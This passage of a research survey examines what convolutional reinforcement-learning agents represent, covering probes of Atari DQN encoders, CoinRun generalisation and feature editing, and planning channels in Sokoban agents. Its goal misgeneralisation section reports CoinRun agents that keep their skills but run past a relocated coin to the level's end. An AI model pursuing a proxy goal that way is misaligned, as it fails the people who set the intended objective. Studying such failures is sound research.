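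They also suggest that the general form of DQN's representation may matter more for its success than the particular features it learns in each game. That fits the scores, but agents can get similar scores from quite different features, so it doesn't follow that DQN computes distances between objects. Its dense layers can combine features in ways that a linear agent can't, and in Pong even random filters gave those layers enough information.

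A list of relations also doesn't guarantee that an agent will use the right ones. In Pong, the linear agent's features include both the distance between its paddle and the ball and the distance between the two paddles. Delfosse and colleagues found that trained agents relied on the distance between the paddles. Liang and colleagues didn't test their agents on altered games, so we don't know which distance their Pong agent relied on.

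### Which positions a probe can read

Probes measure what an encoder represents more directly than game scores do. Anand and colleagues used linear probes on 22 games and found little trace of small objects in an autoencoder. Each probe had to predict the exact value of one byte of the console's memory, out of 256 possibilities, from an embedding of 256 numbers. The table gives average F1 scores for screens from random play.

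| What the probe reads | Most common value | Random encoder | Self-supervised encoder | Encoder trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects, such as balls | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Player | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other objects, such as ghosts | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The self-supervised encoder learned to match patches of one screen with patches of the next, without rewards. It captured much more than the random encoder, especially for small objects. In Pong, its average over all quantities was 0.81, compared with 0.17 for the random encoder.

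The score of 0.17 may reflect the probe's input or scoring as much as the filters. The input was a random summary of 256 numbers, and a prediction that was off by one counted as wrong. The score seems to conflict with the strong Pong play of agents with random filters and with the results of Norton's own probe. That probe fitted weighted sums of all 3,136 convolutional features to the position of the ball and the heights of the paddles, and its scoring gave credit for close predictions. The fits explained between 83% and 98% of the variation on screens that they weren't fitted to.

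There is also reason to be cautious about the high scores. The opponent in Pong keeps its paddle almost level with the ball, so a probe could get the ball's height nearly right from the much larger paddle without detecting the ball. The paddle does not reveal the ball's horizontal position.

In Boxing, an encoder can do well in training without representing the players. Anand and colleagues tested one method that trains an encoder to match whole screens with later ones, which it can almost do using only the game's on-screen clock. The probe scored 0.79 for the clock but only 0.04 to 0.19 for the coordinates of the two boxers. Matching individual patches made information about the boxers more useful for the task, and their scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.56. This is close to Annasamy and Sycara's argument about incentives, and here researchers could measure what the encoder had left out.

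None of the encoders in the table learned by playing. Even the last column shows only what an encoder of this design can represent when researchers train it on the correct positions, which a DQN agent never receives. So we can't judge from these results whether an agent's own filters are shallow.

### From positions to relations

Suppose that a probe could read every position from a trained agent's encoder. It still wouldn't follow that the encoder represents relations. If weighted sums of the features $f$ give the heights of the ball and the paddle, then so does their difference:

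$$\hat y_{\text{ball}} - \hat y_{\text{paddle}} = (w_{\text{ball}} - w_{\text{paddle}}) \cdot f + c$$

where $w_{\text{ball}}$ and $w_{\text{paddle}}$ are the weights of the two probes and $c$ is a constant. The right-hand side is itself a linear probe. It can report whether the ball is above the paddle even if no filter responds to the two together, and it can do so with filters that nobody has trained. The subtraction happens in the probe.

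"The pellet is just to the right of the player" is a harder relation. It holds at one distance and fails at smaller and larger ones, and no weighted sum of the two positions rises and falls like that. If a linear probe could read this relation in parts of the maze that the probe wasn't trained on, the encoder must have combined information about the two objects to some extent. Random filters whose windows cover both objects may do a little of this by chance, so one would have to run the same probe on an untrained encoder to see how much better the trained one does.

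A probe can pick up information that the later layers ignore, so it doesn't show whether the agent uses a relation. Silencing units is a better test of use. One of Norton's Pong agents had only three live units in its first dense layer, so all its behaviour depended on three weighted sums of the features. Two of the units mainly distinguished between moving up, moving down and staying put. The third carried almost no information about the choice of action but helped to estimate future reward, and silencing it still cut the score from +19.4 to +7.4.

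An agent that computes three sums has little capacity to memorise a long list of screens. It plausibly computes something like a difference in height, but nobody has tested whether it does, or whether the difference would involve the ball or the opponent's paddle. If so, it uses a relation that its convolutional filters never learned.

### Why the score says so little

In Freeway, the most extreme case, one of Norton's frozen agents had no live units in its dense layers, so nothing on the screen could affect what it did. It always moved up and made 21 crossings, more than the 18 that people averaged in Blüml and colleagues' experiment. The best agents make about 34. In Pong an agent has to react to the screen, but random filters are enough for that. A high score in either game is weak evidence that an agent's features are rich.

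The success of random filters in Pong also doesn't show that trained filters are shallow. It shows what the game requires of an encoder, and a trained encoder may contain more than that. Training changes the filters even when the game doesn't require it, and in Breakout, agents with trained filters scored about 200 points more than agents with random ones. The scores are compatible with the trained filters having a general ability to locate the ball, or with their using superficial cues that happen to work on a familiar wall of bricks.

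Random filters are most useful here as a baseline, which Witty and colleagues did not include when they retrained on a frozen encoder in Amidar. Norton tested agents with frozen random filters using sticky actions but not moved or recoloured objects, so these experiments don't provide a baseline for the changed games in which trained agents fail.

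## CoinRun and Sokoban: convolutional agents trained on many levels

Atari games offer so little variety that it is hard to tell whether an agent fails because of its network architecture or its narrow training. Randomly generated levels make these causes easier to separate, because a researcher can keep the architecture fixed, vary the number of training levels, and test the agent on new levels from the same generator.

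### Mazes with and without a rule

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) did this with actor-critic agents in small grid mazes, where some objects brought a reward and others a penalty. This is the maze study that Annasamy and Sycara cite. The maximum reward in any maze was 2.1. The table shows results for the simplest type of maze, averaged over the three agents with the highest training rewards.

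| Training mazes | Training reward, both networks | New mazes, dense network | New mazes, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The training rewards didn't predict how differently the agents would do in new mazes. Sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats a move, didn't reveal the difference either, because agents that had overfitted to 10 mazes kept their high scores in those mazes.

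The convolutional network did better than the dense one at every size. It applies the same filters at every position, which suits a game where an object's value doesn't depend on its location.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the rule. In each training maze they flipped the sign of every object's reward with a probability of one half, and kept the result fixed for that maze. An agent could now do well only by memorising which objects were good in which maze. The convolutional agents' training reward was still 2.0 with 1,000 such mazes and fell only with 10,000, to 1.2.

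So this network can memorise 1,000 mazes. Yet when the rewards followed a rule, the same network trained on the same number of mazes earned 2.0 in new ones. It learned something general even though it could have fitted its training mazes by memorising them, which is a good counterexample to Annasamy and Sycara's argument from incentives.

### The gap between training levels and new ones

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, made the same kind of comparison with the standard Atari encoder. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an enemy or other hazard ends the attempt, and the coin is the only reward. They trained every agent with PPO for 256 million steps. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents completed, averaged over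 five runs.

| Training levels | Standard encoder, training levels | Standard encoder, new levels | Impala encoder, training levels | Impala encoder, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

With the standard encoder, the performance gap between training levels and new levels shrank from 33 percentage points to less than 2 as the number of training levels increased. The network, the training method and the amount of training stayed the same, so the difference must come from the number of levels. The deeper Impala encoder had no advantage when trained on 100 levels but a large one when trained on 4,000. A better encoder apparently doesn't help much until it trains on enough levels to learn something general.

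The number of training levels needed depends on the game. In another maze game, where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and needs a memory, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 68% of new ones, while reaching 98% took 64,000 mazes. Random actions during training also helped in CoinRun, as random openings did in Amidar. An Atari game with one maze and one starting position is closer to a single level than to 100, although play within it varies.

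CoinRun suits the standard encoder better than most Atari games do. The image is only 64 pixels wide, so the 36-pixel windows of the last convolutional layer span more than half of it. The view also follows the player, so positions in the image are already relative to the player. An Atari agent might therefore gain less from extra variety than a CoinRun agent does. But agents trained on 100 levels and those trained on 16,000 had the same view, so it can't explain why only the latter generalised.

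### What a convolutional layer detects

These scores measure whole networks, whereas *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the convolutional layers of a CoinRun agent. The researchers trained the agent for about 2 billion steps, with a newly generated level each time, until it failed only about one level in 200. Its network has five convolutional layers and no memory, and takes one image at a time as input.

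The agent's critic estimates the chance of reaching the coin, slightly reduced for the time it will take. A saliency map would trace this estimate back to pixels. Hilton and colleagues traced it back to the activations of a hidden layer, with a method called integrated gradients:

$$\text{attribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations in the layer, $F$ is the rest of the network, which computes the estimate from them, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The method scales all the activations up from zero together and adds up what each one contributes along the way, so the attributions sum exactly to $F(a) - F(0)$.

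Suppose $F$ takes two activations, 2 and 3, and multiplies them to give 6. Each gets an attribution of 3. If $F$ instead added 1.5 times the first to the second, the output and both attributions would be the same. So attribution shows that both features affect the output, but not whether the network combines them or just adds their separate effects. Object saliency maps have the same limitation.

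Hilton and colleagues reduced the layer to a few features using non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds groups of channels that tend to matter together. They then searched recorded play for the image patches that activated each feature most strongly. In the third convolutional layer, where each unit's window is 24 pixels wide, they found features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, the ends of platforms and the edges of boxes. Some features mixed unrelated things, such as buzzsaws and platforms.

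They learned much less from images generated to activate a feature as strongly as possible. For every layer after the first, these were only shapeless clouds of colour. Patches from real play worked better, presumably because they stay within the range of images the network has learned to handle. This is another reason to be cautious about the pictures Annasamy and Sycara decoded from their keys.

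The network occasionally misidentified objects. In one frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall activated the coin feature, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. In another, the network misidentified the crouching player as a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network recognises objects by small arrangements of pixels, which is enough in a game with only a few kinds of object.

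These features recognise objects superficially, but they aren't tied to the training trajectories, because they detect the right objects in layouts the agent has never seen.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

Hilton and colleagues tested their labels by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction of a feature among the layer's 32 channels, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

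removes whatever part of the activations lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. They multiplied the weights of the next convolutional layer by $P$, so that the layer could no longer receive the feature. Most features turned out to be close to a single channel, so the edit roughly amounts to disconnecting one channel. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused it to fail.

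| Agent | Hit a buzzsaw | Hit an enemy moving left | Hit an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Unedited, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into buzzsaws about 34 times as often and left its other abilities intact. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also caused more collisions with right-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

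The last row shows the results for complete blindness. The feature's label is right, but the network must also have other ways to detect buzzsaws, because the edit produced only about 39% of the rise in buzzsaw collisions that complete blindness did.

The Atari studies lack this kind of evidence. The edit to one convolutional layer's output changes the agent's behaviour as expected from the feature's label. This shows that the layer represents particular hazards and that the agent relies on that representation to avoid them.

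### Do varied levels produce readable features?

Hilton and colleagues found such features only in agents that had trained on many levels. When they trained an agent on 100 levels, the critic's value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained. The features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects. Agents playing Amidar may have similarly used the displayed score to track time.

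This result comes closer than any of the Atari results to showing that convolutional features overfit. But the method picks out the features that matter most to the critic, so the layer may also have contained a coin detector that the later layers did not use. Freezing the encoder and retraining the later layers on many levels would test this.

The diversity hypothesis, which came from such comparisons, holds that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training is varied enough at that level. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects but not their appearance or the rules of the game. Consistent with the hypothesis, the layer that locates objects was readable, while the earlier layers seemed to have memorised combinations of colours and the later layers mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

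To measure the effect, the researchers trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two of the researchers then judged eight features per agent by whether each feature responded consistently to the same objects and affected the critic's estimate in a sensible way. The table shows the average of their four ratings for each number of levels.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Interpretable features | Range of ratings |
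|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the differences aren't due to some of them playing badly. The trend is clear, but the measurements are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because the critic's estimates are smoother for agents trained on fewer levels. They stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

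Agents trained on 3,000 levels completed 90% of new levels, although the raters could interpret only about a third of their features. A feature is therefore not necessarily overfitted just because nobody can interpret it.

### The coin in the wrong place

In every training level, the coin was at the end, next to a long wall. Hilton and colleagues point out that a network can divide the credit between the two in many ways. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The only way to find out what the agent is pursuing is to separate the coin from the wall.

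In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the Impala encoder on 100,000 CoinRun levels and then placed the coin at random. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward.

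The share of coins an agent collects can be misleading, since the coin often lies in the agent's path. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also tested the critic. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no discernible difference to it in a comparison of 950 images. Their saliency maps had highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, but did not show whether the coin mattered at all.

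They then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This suggests that the critic had learned to value being near the wall, while the actor had learned to go right. The two share one convolutional encoder and differ only in the layers after it, so those layers must have used different cues from the same features. The coin may well have been among the features that neither used.

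Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels weakened the shortcut, and far fewer agents ignored the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere.

In another game from the same study by Langosco and colleagues, agents controlling a mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. They kept using the location as a cue until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. So how much variety an agent needs depends on the shortcut as well as the game.

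Training on a hundred thousand levels didn't teach the agent to tell the coin from the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end. The varied layouts did give the agent reason to learn about gaps and enemies. But varied training removes a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation the shortcut relies on, in this case the one between the coin and the end of the level.

Training on varied layouts also doesn't remove superficial preferences. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, following colour rather than shape.

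### Planned moves in Sokoban

Most of the features Hilton and colleagues found in CoinRun describe a single object or edge. In the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have found convolutional features that depend on several objects at once. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets inside a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. An agent has to consider where a box needs to go before moving it.

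The agents in these studies use a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three convolutional layers with memory. Each stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them from the numbers at that square and its neighbours. All three layers run three times before each move. Like the Atari agents, the network learns from reward alone and has no separate model of the game's rules.

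In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict two facts about each square: whether the agent will later push a box off it, and in which direction, and whether the player will step onto it, and from which side. Each probe's only inputs are the 32 numbers stored for that square, and its output is one of five answers (four directions or "never"), so it has just 160 weights.

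The probes did far better than ones that read the board itself. They hardly improved when they were also given the neighbouring squares, which means the network stores information about a square at that square. When the researchers drew the predictions for a whole board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

The linear probes used in Atari might have computed a relation from two positions by themselves. A probe that reads one square in Sokoban can't do that. An empty floor square looks the same in every level, but whether a box will cross it moving right depends on where the boxes, targets and walls are. If the probe can predict this from the network's activations at that square, the network has already combined that information there. The probe also uses the same weights at every square, so it isn't reading a list of positions memorised from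 training.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses these predictions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a slightly longer one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. They then added a probe's weights to the network's memory at selected squares:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

where $g_{x,y}$ is the list of 32 numbers at the square and $w_k$ is the probe's weights for answer $k$. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

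Changes to the last layer worked in 98.8% of cases for the player's route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random weights of similar size. Changes to the other two layers worked less reliably for boxes (56.2% and 72.7%) but still much better than random ones.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test. They trained a DRC agent on 900,000 levels and intervened on states from difficult levels that nobody had designed for the test. Their probe for box moves had an F1 score of 0.86 and could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Using this probe to change a box's direction worked in 49% of cases on average, or 82.5% if they counted success in any of the three other directions. The probe for the player's moves had an F1 score of 0.72, but intervening with it changed the agent's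 action in only 7% of cases.

Both groups also found that the predictions improved when the agent had extra time before its first move. Six extra steps let it solve 4.7% more levels. Some agents gained time by walking in circles at the start of a level, although each step slightly reduces their reward. An agent that only looked up a stored answer would not benefit from the extra time.

### How a plan spreads across the board

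In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined all 96 channels in the network's three layers by hand, without probes. They found that 59 hold parts of the planned route. One channel, for instance, is active at the squares from which a box will move right. They couldn't find a pattern in 21 others.

To check the labels, they erased what channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing this from all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

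The weights between these channels show how the network builds a route. In a row of squares with a box on square 2 and a target on square 5, the first layers activate the "push right" channel at square 2, where the box stands, and at square 4, from which one more push reaches the target. One set of weights then copies activations one square to the right, from 2 to 3, and another copies them one square to the left, from 4 to 3, where the two halves of the route meet. Negative signals at the target stop the route from continuing past it. If a wall blocks the route, a negative signal spreads back along it and cancels it, so that another route can replace it.

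When two routes are about equally good, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only one route stays active. In one such level, removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

In effect, the copying weights encode the game's rule that a box pushed right moves one square right. Because the weights are convolutional, the rule applies at every square. The designers of Schema Networks had to build local rules of this form into their system, whereas the Sokoban agent learned this one by training on reward. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they trained separately.

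The channels also explain why the probe for the player's moves had so little effect. The player's planned path affects the next action only when no push is under way, and the probes gave weight to some channels that merely correlate with the plan. Directly changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, compared with 53.2% for the player channels and 99.7% for the channels that hold the next action.

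The groups don't fully agree on whether to call this search. Bush and colleagues describe it as a parallel search from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted, with low confidence, that the agent compares complete plans by their value, because they could find no representation of such values. A year later, they found that the agent extends routes from both ends, and they also found competition between routes. Either way, the convolutional features depend on how boxes, walls and targets are arranged, and changing these features changes the agent's moves.

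### Larger boards, and what an Atari agent lacks

The Sokoban network ends in dense layers that accept only the 10×10 boards used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with simple probes that read the next action at each square and pool the results. The convolutional core, which was not retrained, then solved 64 of 484 test levels larger than 10 squares in both directions, and 221 of 486 levels no larger than the training boards.

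In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues got the agent to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the copying weights by 1.4, which kept long routes from fading. The success rate on large boards is modest, but any success there rules out the possibility that the agent relies on a list of fixed positions. The study also separates the convolutional layers from the dense ones, as few Atari experiments do, because the convolutional part carried over to boards that the original dense layers couldn't take as input.

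An Atari agent differs in several ways that could each matter:

- **Distance.** Nine rounds of 3×3 filters can carry information at least nine squares before every move, enough to cross the playable area. The standard Atari encoder runs once, and its windows cover only 36 pixels.
- **Resolution.** The Sokoban layers keep one cell for every square. The Atari encoder reduces the whole screen to a 7×7 map.
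- **Vision.** Bush and colleagues gave their agent a symbolic board, and Taufeeque and colleagues used images with one coloured pixel per square. Neither agent had to learn what a box looks like from many pixels.
- **Variety.** The agents trained on hundreds of thousands of levels, and no memorised route through one solves another.

Recurrence may not be essential, because both groups also report signs of planning in a ResNet, a deep convolutional network without memory. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, so the result extends beyond Sokoban. Training the DRC network on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 Sokoban levels would show how much its planning depends on the variety of levels, as the equivalent experiment did for CoinRun.
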